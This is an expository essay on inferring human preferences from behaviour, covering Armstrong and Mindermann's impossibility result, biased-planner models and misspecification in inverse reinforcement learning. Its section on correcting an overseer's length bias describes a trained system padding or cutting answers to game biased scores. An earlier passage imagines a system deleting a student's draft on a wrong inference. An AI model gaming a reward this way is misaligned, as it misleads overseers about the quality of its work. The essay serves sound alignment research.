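Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated the harmless part of this ambiguity, which they call representational, from the part that a good experiment can remove. Representational ambiguity is harmless because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change what the person would do in any environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes express the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

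Amin and Singh call the other part experimental, because it arises when the observer has seen the person in too few environments. Suppose a commuter always takes the coast road, which is both the fastest route and the prettiest. Their behaviour fits either a preference for speed or a preference for scenery. If roadworks make the coast road slow, the commuter's next choice shows which it was. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can set up any environment needs only a small number of them to recover the reward function as fully as possible. Only Ng and Russell's zero reward function can never be ruled out, because someone with no preferences might do anything.

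But Amin and Singh assume that the person behaves optimally in each environment. Without that assumption, a commuter who stays on the slow coast road may love the sea or may be driving out of habit, and a planner that includes a strong habit can also match whatever they do in the next test. New environments only show the observer more of the person's policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows the whole policy.

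An observer can make progress by assuming a particular kind of imperfection instead of perfect rationality. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers people who discount the future inconsistently. Such a person might wait an extra day for a larger payment when both dates are a year off, but refuse to wait when the smaller payment is available today. For several forms of this behaviour, the paper describes exactly which reward functions remain indistinguishable. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who begins badly and improves with practice. It assumes either that the person's average shortfall shrinks towards zero or that their behaviour settles into the Boltzmann pattern. The paper proves that some methods of inferring the reward function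 are guaranteed to work under these conditions, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies confirmation bias, which can take the form of learning more from good results than from bad ones. A biased user in one environment can act exactly like an unbiased user in another environment with rescaled rewards. Passive observation doesn't distinguish them, so the paper turns to active intervention, which is a better way to find out what someone would do in situations that haven't come up. Intervention can expose a bias whose general form the researchers have assumed, but it can't replace that assumption because it only reveals more of the user's policy.

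### Simplicity as a way out

Results like Theorem 1, known as No Free Lunch theorems, are common in learning theory. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with any number, because every continuation fits some rule. People still expect 10, because "add two each time" is a much simpler rule than one that gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 317. Preferring simpler explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor, usually makes learning possible despite these theorems. So perhaps the simplest planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour are the right ones.

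To test this idea, Armstrong and Mindermann use the most general measure of simplicity they know, Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a short program, such as "print 01 half a million times". For a record of a million coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the record. An observer who prefers simplicity gives each explanation a weight that halves with every extra bit (a single 0 or 1) in its program.

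Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. For a code reviewer, these pairs amount to the following.

- The reviewer wants nothing at all, and produces these verdicts regardless. This pairs the indifferent planner with a reward function that is zero everywhere.
- The reviewer wants only to give the verdicts they do give. Each verdict that matches the policy is worth 1 and every other verdict is worth 0, and a greedy planner, which takes whatever pays most at once, picks the matching one.
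- The reviewer hates giving the verdicts they do give, and always does what they hate most. This reverses the sign of both parts of the previous pair.

A system that relied on any of these accounts to serve a reviewer would be useless or harmful. The first account implies that anything the system did would be equally good. The second implies that the flawed approval was perfect because the reviewer gave it. The third implies that everything the reviewer has ever approved went badly against their preferences.

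These pairs are also very short to describe. Anyone with a program for the policy can turn it into a degenerate pair with a few extra lines, and anyone with a program for a compatible pair can turn it into a program for the policy by applying p to R. So

length of a degenerate pair ≤ length of the policy + a little,

length of the policy ≤ length of any compatible pair + a little.

Suppose the shortest program for a reviewer's policy is a million bits long and each of these conversions takes 200 bits. Each degenerate pair then takes at most 1,000,200 bits, and no compatible pair, however sensible, can take fewer than 999,800. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest, within 400 bits of the minimum.

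Something similar has long been possible with the Boltzmann model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trivial solution in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For the overseer who picks A 73 per cent of the time, the rewards for A and B are −0.31 and −1.31, which differ by 1, as they did in the fitted reward model. These rewards always reproduce the choices exactly, so a good fit is no evidence that a model has captured what the overseer wants.

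### The mirror image

Armstrong and Mindermann's other construction starts from the sensible pair, the one that matches our judgements about what a person wants and how they go wrong. Call it (p, R). Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

If a reviewer's verdicts fit someone who wants working software and makes some mistakes, they also fit someone who wants broken software and is nearly always mistaken about how to get it. The second description needn't be longer, because it can replace "highest" with "lowest" in the planner and reverse the sign of the rewards. An observer therefore can't choose between them by picking the simpler one, and a system that chose wrongly would work steadily against the reviewer.

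This argument holds even if the sensible pair is the simplest of all. But in that case the observer could identify it with a very crude assumption, such as that people do better than chance at getting what they want. The serious question is whether the sensible pair is among the simplest, because if it isn't, an observer who favours simplicity would pass over it.

### Is the sensible explanation longer?

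Armstrong and Mindermann believe that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones. They call this a conjecture because "sensible" means agreeing with human judgements about rationality, which nobody has defined precisely. If somebody had, they could program the definition into a system, and most of the problem would be solved.

They give three arguments for it. First, human irrationality takes a long description, because a full account has to state how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. Second, deciding what counts as irrational involves choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. They cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and 1983 work showing that people's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Whoever decomposes a person's policy is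 therefore adding information about their own culture and circumstances. Third, people have looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour for thousands of years without finding one. Revealed preference, the best-known attempt in economics, treats whatever people choose as what they prefer. That is often a fair approximation, but somebody who fails an exam didn't necessarily want to fail it.

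None of these arguments quite proves the point. Even if the sensible pair is extremely complicated, it could still be the shortest way to write down the policy. Perhaps the most compact description of a reviewer's million verdicts is a list of what they care about and a list of their usual errors. The degenerate pairs, which contain the policy, would then have to include the sensible pair and a step that applies it, making them slightly longer. In the example, the sensible pair could be shorter by up to 400 bits, and a difference of even 20 bits would give it about a million times the weight of a degenerate pair. The failure of earlier searches doesn't settle much either, since physicists haven't finished their search for simple laws and few people conclude that none exist.

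The best reply to the critics is that a sensible pair contains more information than the policy. Anyone who has the pair can calculate how far the person falls short of their own aims in every situation. Under the first two degenerate pairs the person never falls short, and under the third they always fall short by the same amount. The sensible pair must be at least as long as the shortest program that produces both the policy and the detailed pattern of errors. Unless some short calculation derives that pattern from the policy, the sensible pair has to be longer than the degenerate ones. The critics would be right if such a calculation exists, but nobody has found one.

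A NeurIPS reviewer questioned the same step in an earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. The draft assumed that the pattern of errors was complex even to someone who knew the policy, which the reviewer called a strong assumption without justification. The reviewer also complained that a constant in the proofs could be very large, and that the degenerate pairs were among the simplest only in the sense of belonging to a set whose size grew exponentially with that constant. Armstrong and Mindermann explained the assumption in their reply, and the reviewer found the explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. The published version gives qualitative arguments for the claim and presents it as a conjecture, which seems about right for the strength of the case.

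It would also help to know whether brains work by anything like a planner and a reward function. If they don't, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may have dozens of parts, some that look partly like wants and partly like habits. An observer with that program could predict every verdict but would still have to decide which parts to serve and which to correct. This possibility favours the conjecture, since people would then be adding the neat division into wants and errors to the description.

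Complexity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every degenerate pair takes millions of characters. The shortest descriptions in any two languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that reasonable languages can express their constructions briefly. The greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop and a comparison. They admit that what makes a language reasonable is an open question. A language that could describe human wants briefly would have most of human psychology built into it, so choosing it would amount to assuming the answer. People may have something like this language in their heads, which would explain why it feels easy to tell what others want but hard to write down how we do it.

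Armstrong and Mindermann also consider changing the measure of complexity. One option is to penalise explanations that take long to run, because applying the greedy planner to its reward function means computing the policy once for every available action. This doesn't affect the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy. They show that the penalty doesn't rule out the other degenerate pairs either if a planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of only one part fails because in each degenerate pair either the planner or the reward function is trivial. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but someone could then explain half of the person's behaviour with one degenerate pair and half with another.

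### The comparison with physics

A different kind of objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists look for laws and starting conditions that together produce everything that happens. An equally accurate theory could have empty starting conditions and a single law that lists every event in order. It would be barely longer than the shortest description of those events, for the same reason as before. Physicists don't worry about this theory, so it isn't obvious why anyone should worry about the degenerate pairs.

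*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, answers with an invented rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. The two theories make the same predictions in every experiment, so a physicist can use either. The choice does matter with preferences, because a system meant to serve somebody takes the reward function out of the pair and acts on it without the planner. Two pairs with identical predictions can then lead to completely different actions.

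Critics can answer that physicists want to predict events and also to know what would have happened under different starting conditions. A law that merely lists events gives the same list whatever the starting conditions, so physicists too need the right division between laws and starting conditions. They can find it because each experiment sets up new starting conditions and lets the same laws act on them. Nobody can do this with a person, because nobody can give a person's planner a different reward function and see what changes. Bernheim and colleagues came close with their riskless bags of tickets. They controlled what each choice paid and so could recognise a wrong one, but only because they assumed that people prefer more money.

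### Asking the overseer

Asking people what they want does not solve the problem, because their answers are behaviour too. A complete policy includes what the reviewer would say to any question, and the indifferent planner produces those answers just as it produces verdicts. A reviewer who says "I care about security and I should have checked that line" could want security, want to seem careful, or want nothing.

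The objection is stronger than that, because a statement of this kind is about the reviewer's wants and errors, while a verdict is only about a patch. An observer who accepts only explanations that make such statements roughly true can rule out the degenerate pairs, since someone who wants nothing could hardly be truthful in saying they want secure code. This is probably the most useful thing a developer could do. But it assumes that people are mostly sincere and know themselves fairly well, which the recorded words don't establish.

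Suppose a reviewer often says that security matters to them but approves most patches unread. One explanation is that they do care but had an excuse each time, such as a deadline or a headache. A simpler explanation is that they like people to think they care, and many of their colleagues would draw that conclusion. People seem to use simplicity when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is compatible with this, but it implies that people must also be using something else.

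### What the theorem excludes

Theorem 1 shows only that a unique reward function can't be recovered from behaviour without any assumption about the planner. More data or a more powerful system doesn't help, because the theorem holds even with complete data and unlimited computing power. The second argument makes it doubtful that a general preference for simplicity can be the missing assumption, and the mirror image shows that such a preference can't be the only assumption.

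Every compatible pair predicts the same behaviour, so a system can still predict what the overseer will do. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that existing methods perform well enough in practice, even without a guarantee of finding the true reward function, and complained that Armstrong and Mindermann reported no evidence from people. This is a fair point for systems that only have to imitate. If a car should drive as its owner drives, any compatible pair will do. But the choice of pair matters when a system should do better than the person, or act in situations the person has never faced. For example, an assistant may need to write the patches a reviewer would have wanted, rather than whatever they would have approved.

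### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann give the name normative assumptions to the beliefs that fill the gap. These are beliefs about which reward functions are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and no one can derive them from observation alone. They compare the situation to David Hume's point that no description of how things are, by itself, implies how they ought to be. In terms of probability, the chance of seeing some verdicts if the reward function is R is

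P(verdicts | R) = sum over planners p of P(p) × P(verdicts | R, p),

and nobody can calculate it without P(p), the probability of each planner.

The three patches allow for 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of verdicts. If an observer thought every possible planner equally probable, each reward function would have the same one in eight chance of producing the reviewer's verdicts, so the observer would learn nothing from them about what the reviewer wants. If the observer instead gives the rational planner a 90 per cent probability and spreads the remaining 10 per cent evenly over all possible planners, the chance of these verdicts is 0.9 + 0.1/8 = 0.9125 if the reviewer doesn't mind holes and 0.1/8 = 0.0125 if the reviewer does. The verdicts then favour the hypothesis that the reviewer doesn't mind holes by 73 to 1.

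That strong conclusion may well be wrong, because the observer has given very little probability to a reviewer who overlooks things. Suppose the observer instead gives 45 per cent to the rational planner and 45 per cent to one that is rational but never notices holes. The chance of seeing these verdicts is then 0.9125 if the reviewer doesn't mind holes and 0.4625 if they do, so the verdicts favour the reviewer who doesn't mind by only about 2 to 1. The verdicts are the same as before, and only the observer's assumptions about planners have changed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 paper by Milli and others as a warning that a system with the wrong model of a person can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

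Reasonable people can also disagree about which planner to assume. In the discussion under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, one commenter compares a coffee drinker with somebody who has never tried heroin. We might say that the coffee drinker would rather not need coffee and that their daily cup is a kind of mistake. A system could use similar reasoning to conclude that people want heroin, because they act as if they do once they have tried it, and that abstaining is the mistake. Both accounts fit the behaviour, but almost everyone would reject the second.

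Theorem 1 applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people constantly judge that somebody has acted against their own interests, and others often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions about wants and errors that go beyond favouring simple explanations and that they didn't get from observation alone. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating something as having beliefs and desires to predict what it will do. The preference stance means treating somebody as having wants to satisfy those wants, and an explanation that is good for one purpose may be poor for the other.

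People may agree because they are born with similar expectations about each other, or because they learn them as children when adults explain what somebody "really meant". Each person may also know their own wants from the inside and assume that others' are much the same. Miller's comparison of Americans and Indians suggests that culture contributes too. Whatever its source, agreement doesn't make the shared assumption correct. If a whole profession thinks that caution about some risk is irrational, a system that learned its standards from them would "correct" the cautious reviewers too.

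Some researchers hope to find a more principled assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends resource rationality, which assumes that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. On this view, many biases are sensible shortcuts, and what a person wants is what they would choose if they could think for longer. Because this limits which planners are possible, it may avoid the problem with assuming simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea and doubted it, expecting it to be extremely difficult to apply. They also argued that it explains biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced, and so assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

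## Building the overseer's known biases into the inference

The inference requires some assumption about the planner, and an engineer can base it on what psychologists have learned about how people make mistakes. If people give too much weight to whatever is close at hand, the engineer can write a planner with this bias, leave its strength unknown, and search for the preferences and strength that together best explain what a person did. The Boltzmann model treats every departure from the best choice as a random slip. With a biased planner, the engineer can attribute some departures to the bias, and so infer a preference from a choice that went against it.

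### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a planner of this kind for people who hold false beliefs and make plans they later abandon. One of its examples is a person who smokes every day and wishes they didn't. A model that treats the smoking as what the person really wants may predict their smoking very well and still get their values wrong.

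They model the abandoned plans with hyperbolic discounting, a form of inconsistent impatience in which people refuse a wait that starts today but would accept the same wait if it started a year from now. It divides a reward's value by 1 + k × d, where d is the delay and k measures the person's impatience.

In the simulations, a person walks across a grid of squares to find somewhere to eat. Alice sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Each restaurant has one value on arrival and another a moment later, so donuts can be delightful at first and regrettable afterwards. Suppose the donuts are worth 6 on arrival and −4 one step later, a total of 2, while the cafe is worth 3 and then 3 again, a total of 6. If k is 1, the donut shop is three steps away and the cafe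 is five, Alice's values at the start are

donuts: 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.70, cafe: 3/6 + 3/7 = 0.93,

so she heads for the cafe. Two steps later the donut shop is one step away and the cafe three, and the values are

donuts: 6/2 − 4/3 = 1.67, cafe: 3/4 + 3/5 = 1.35,

so she goes in for donuts, though the cafe is worth three times as much to her overall. Evans and colleagues call Alice naive, because she expects to go on weighing things as she did at the start. Beth is sophisticated, which means that she foresees the change of mind and plans around it.

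To work backwards from a path, Evans and colleagues describe each possible walker by their beliefs about the restaurants, the value they put on each one, whether they discount naively, in the sophisticated way or not at all, how steeply they discount, and how often they slip at random. Bayes's rule then gives

P(description | path) ∝ P(path | description) × P(description),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A program goes through a grid of values for each part of the description and works out how probable the observed path would be for every combination. Every value within set limits starts out equally probable.

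The two main explanations for Alice's path are that her steps are close to random or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the donut shop. If the noodle shop in Beth's neighbourhood is closed, another possible explanation for her path is that she headed there believing it was open and settled for the cafe when she found out. The calculation allows for all these explanations and records which assumptions go together. For example, a strong liking for noodles explains Beth's path only if she also thought the noodle shop was open.

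Modelling the bias can reverse the conclusion that a simple count would give. In one example, the same walker goes to the donut shop twice and the cafe once, and the inferred probability that they prefer the cafe is 0.59 when the model includes hyperbolic discounting. Without it, the inference is that they prefer donuts, and the cafe trip has to be treated as noise.

Evans and colleagues then compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people saw two walks that suggested a liking for the cafe, then saw Alice's or Beth's path and rated several explanations for it. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. In another, 31 people explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without seeing the earlier walks or being told that the walker knew the area. The three explanations they gave most often were also the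 model's top three, and both the people and the model ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. One person wrote of Alice's path that the walker "did not know there was a closer location". In the last experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54 per cent judged that the walker preferred the cafe.

The agreement between 54 per cent and 0.59 is weaker than it looks. The 54 per cent has a margin of error of 7 points either way, so it is consistent with an even split. The two numbers also measure different things, because if everyone in a crowd were 59 per cent sure of the cafe, they would all have answered "cafe". The written explanations are better evidence that the model interprets behaviour roughly as people do. But the walkers were drawings with no wants, so nobody could check whether the people or the model had interpreted them correctly. Evans and colleagues list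 an alternative to human judgement as a priority for later work.

A bias can even be useful if the engineer understands it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a grid with a hole in it. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards on the other squares, and so reveals nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and moves up or down towards the larger reward, which shows where it is.

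### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

An engineer usually doesn't know which bias is affecting a person's behavior. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An engineer who assumed hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a system acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

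Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They trained a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. To infer a person's rewards, they could then hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until its output matched what the person did.

Because of the impossibility result, they needed some assumptions. They assumed throughout that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't rule out the mirror image, so they tried two further assumptions to exclude it:

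- **Known rewards.** The researchers know what the person wants in some tasks. They train the network on those tasks and then use it to infer the rewards in the others.
- **Near-optimal planning.** The researchers know none of the rewards but assume that the person plans fairly well. They first train the network to copy a simulated perfect planner, and then adjust the network and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

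Shah and colleagues tested both on 8,000 simulated demonstrations in random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. The demonstrators were an optimal planner, five biased ones and a noisy version of each. The biased planners included naive and sophisticated discounters, a short-sighted one, and two that misjudged the risk of slipping onto the wrong square. The researchers then gave the inferred rewards to a perfect planner and measured how much of the maximum true reward it collected. The average was 67 per cent when the network assumed optimal behaviour and 80 per cent when the network assumed Boltzmann choice. Learning the demonstrator's planner raised the average to 86 per cent under the near-optimal assumption and to about 90 per cent with known rewards.

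Shah and colleagues were less impressed than these numbers suggest, because a neural network only approximates planning. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning program recovered rewards worth 98 per cent of the maximum, while the learned networks recovered only 86 to 89 per cent. They concluded that this loss far outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. But in their full results, the exact program averaged only 72 per cent over all twelve demonstrators. It reached 96 per cent or more for four of the five biased demonstrators without noise, even though it had no model of any bias. For a demonstrator who was unbiased and noisy, it fell to 9 per cent. Learning was the safer choice for someone who didn't know what kind of demonstrator to expect, but it scored about ten points lower when the exact program's simple assumption was nearly right.

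The test may also have favored the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square shows where it is, however odd the route, so a system can go straight there and stay. In approval data, the bias often affects the verdict itself, so there may be no correct verdict to observe.

For an overseer who reviews code, the nearest equivalent of the known rewards is a set of test cases with right answers, such as patches with planted security holes. An engineer could use these to learn how the reviewer tends to err, then account for those errors when interpreting ordinary reviews. This works only if the reviewer judges test cases and ordinary work the same way. Shah and colleagues call their own version of that assumption very strong, because people may have habits specific to particular tasks. A reviewer who suspects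 a test may also check more carefully than usual.

### Evidence from inside the reasoner

The way an overseer reaches a verdict can provide evidence that the verdict itself does not. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player who holds two kings. The shared cards include a king and two tens, which gives her a full house. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, staking the money needed to see his cards.

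She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short programs that she could be following. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Someone who could read her program would know whether she wanted to win or lose. Watching her play other hands would also help, since the programs disagree when she has strong cards and Bob looks nervous. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that drawing conclusions about someone from other occasions already relies on a great many normative assumptions.

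Reading the program requires assumptions too. A programmer gave one of its numbers the name "chance of winning", but quantities in a brain have no labels. A researcher could look for a quantity that rises whenever the player's cards are strong and reasonably take it for an estimate of the chance of winning. Even then, a player who calls when that number is high could in principle want to lose and always act against that aim. To rule this out, the researcher has to assume that people's reasoning mostly serves their aims, which is a weaker and more plausible assumption than a full theory of human bias.

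Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar problem in *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017). Someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Inferring the pilot's values from the blow requires knowing what happened in his mind beforehand, which a video doesn't show.

A code review tool could record which files a reviewer opened and how long they spent on each. If they approved a change without opening the file with the security hole, and nobody had told them about the hole, they can't have knowingly accepted the risk. This record would help distinguish reviewers who missed the hole from those who didn't mind it, and it requires far fewer assumptions about psychology than a model of attention.

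### Why good predictions are not enough

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano imagines an engineer who has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The engineer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he thinks it remains wide open.

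Engineers normally improve a model by making it predict better, but the table already predicts perfectly. A system that follows it will do exactly what the person would have done, mistakes included. To do better, the system needs a model of the person's mistakes to specify which part of their behaviour to discard. That is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

He doubts that anyone can write a general error model, because people are not rational agents with some noise on top. If there is a principled answer to what the brain optimises, he thinks it is most likely something like reproductive success, which is not what anybody means by a person's wants. He expects describing all our imperfections to be about as hard as describing all our behaviour. He thinks a simple error model will do for narrow tasks where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another,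 but not for designing a city or running a company.

Some of Shah and colleagues' results support him. The method that best predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves on new maps inferred almost the worst rewards. It trained the network and the rewards together without first teaching the network to plan well. It predicted 72 per cent of the moves, but the rewards it inferred were worth less than 3 per cent of the maximum. With the initial training, the network predicted 64 per cent of the moves and recovered rewards worth 88 per cent. The exact planning program predicted only 26 per cent of the moves but recovered rewards worth 98 per cent. Several moves are often equally good, so a wrong prediction doesn't necessarily mean the inferred goal is wrong.

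The same point applies to language models trained on large records of people's choices in psychology experiments, such as Centaur (2025). Critics dispute whether such a model explains how people think, but even if it predicted every choice correctly, it would only be a version of Christiano's table. It could still help estimate whether a reviewer would have rejected the same patch with uglier code. The engineer would then have two verdicts and would still need to decide which one reflected the reviewer's preference. Predicting errors separates them from preferences only when something other than the verdicts has already identified the errors, as when a researcher plants the hole.

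A wrong explanation of someone's behaviour can even predict it better than a nearly correct one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong can easily score lower. Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to expect a detailed enough record to reveal small differences in behaviour between someone working towards a goal and someone who likes the work. But they point to language modelling, where models that ignored grammatical structure predicted the next word better than models built around it.

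They also simulated a procrastinator who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last one. A rational person would do the task at once or never, because waiting only reduces the reward. After six days of waiting, a standard model with random noise assigned a high probability to the task being worth less to the person than the effort. When the person finished on the last day, the same model could explain the whole sequence only as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the person not caring about the task.

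Steinhardt and Evans note that an engineer may also misdescribe a person by assuming they have options or information they don't have. For instance, if someone walks to a cafe without knowing it has closed, an engineer who assumes they knew may conclude that they wanted a walk. Similar mistakes can occur with approval data. If a junior reviewer has no power to block a senior colleague's patches, an engineer who assumes otherwise will conclude that the reviewer likes everything the colleague writes.

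### A correction of the wrong size

Perhaps an engineer can remove just one well-documented bias without a complete model of a person's errors. But this requires knowing how large the bias is, and the size of a bias such as anchoring is hard to measure in any one person.

An overseer who scores answers out of ten might add half a point for every hundred words, on top of what the answer is worth to them. Answer A has 400 words and is worth 6, so it scores 8. Answer B has 200 words and is worth 5.5, so it scores 6.5. An engineer who knows about the bias subtracts points for length, but has to guess how many.

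| Points subtracted per 100 words | A's corrected score | B's corrected score | A's lead over B | Distance from the true lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 8 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 (the right size) | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 4.7 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 |

Without any correction, the system exaggerates A's lead but still prefers the better answer. A subtraction of 1.5 points makes it prefer the worse one, and by a wide margin. In general, the error in the lead is

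(true bias − subtracted bias) × difference in length,

so the corrected lead is further from the truth than the raw one whenever the engineer subtracts more than twice the true bias. A smaller mistake can also do harm. Subtracting 0.9 brings the estimated lead slightly closer to the truth than no correction would, but it still reverses the order of the answers.

Training would make things worse. A system rewarded with the raw scores would learn to pad its answers, because each hundred words of padding raises the score by half a point. If the engineer subtracted 1.5 points per hundred words, each hundred words of padding would lower the score by a full point, and the system would learn to cut useful material whenever the overseer valued a hundred words of it at less than one point.

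An engineer could easily use the wrong estimate of an overseer's bias, since the estimate may come from a different task or from an average over people. If half the overseers have no length bias and the other half add a full point per hundred words, an average correction of half a point per hundred words is wrong for all of them. It also discounts the unbiased overseers' genuine preference for thorough answers.

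The engineer could instead treat the size of the bias as unknown, as Evans and colleagues did with impatience, and infer it along with the preferences. If the bias could be anything from 0 to 1.5, this comparison doesn't show which answer is better, and the system should learn little from it. A simpler solution is to compare answers of the same length, so that the bias cancels out whatever its size. This works only for a bias that depends on something the engineer can measure and hold fixed.

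### How much error the inference can tolerate

Any model of an overseer will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. It measures the distance between the assumed planner and the real one by the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they become more different.

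Hong and colleagues reach a discouraging result for settings with a continuous range of actions. For any record of behaviour and any distance, however small, they show that there is a possible person who stays within that distance of the assumed planner in every situation, and for whom each recorded action is the most probable one, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared distance between the two rewards is more than half the largest possible.

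In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter determines whether they prefer low numbers or high ones. The person prefers low numbers but wildly overvalues a tiny interval around 1, so they choose 1, and the engineer infers that they prefer high numbers. The interval can be arbitrarily narrow, so the person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to what the engineer assumed.

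This person is contrived. The fault lies exactly where the engineer happened to look, and numbers just outside the interval have no special appeal. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it doesn't become attractive again as the reward rises further. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. If the real and assumed planners both meet the condition, then

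average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The number c measures how sharply the probability of the observed behaviour falls as the reward moves away from the best-fitting value. With c at 2 and a divergence of 0.1, the average squared error is at most 0.1, and halving the divergence halves this limit. With c at 0.01, the limit is 20, which may guarantee nothing. An overseer who approves almost everything would have a c close to zero, because their verdicts hardly depend on what they want.

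Reasonable people can violate the condition. Hong and colleagues give an example of a small grid in which going up is the best move when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They also assume that only one reward function fits the data, which leaves out the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. The guarantee therefore applies only after someone makes the normative assumptions that pick out one reward function.

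In their experiments, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the divergence. They first used small grids, where simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping or were too impatient, and then a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. They also recorded ten people playing the game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Mixing more of this human policy into the assumed planner improved the estimate of the pad's position. This is encouraging, but the inferred preference was a single number in every experiment, and an overseer's preferences about code or essays are far more complicated.

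Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which wrong assumptions are harmless given unlimited data. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and their stricter standard requires the two functions to rank all policies in the same order.

The Boltzmann model does fairly well by the weaker standard, since it still finds the best policies if the person takes every action with nonzero probability and takes the best action most often in every situation. By the stricter standard, it tolerates only a wrong value of β. For example, suppose three options are truly worth 3, 2 and 1, and a person picks them 50, 10 and 40 per cent of the time. The Boltzmann model correctly ranks the first option highest but places the third above the second. A system that needs only the best option will still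 find it, but one that has to choose between the other two will pick the worse one. If a bias is strong enough to make the person choose the third option most often, the model fails by both standards.

Other models are more fragile, and one that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error at all. Nearly all models also fail if they contain the wrong discount rate or a wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes. The second problem arises when an overseer has a false belief about what an action will cause and the engineer assumes that the belief is true. Even unlimited data then can't guarantee that the engineer finds the best policies.

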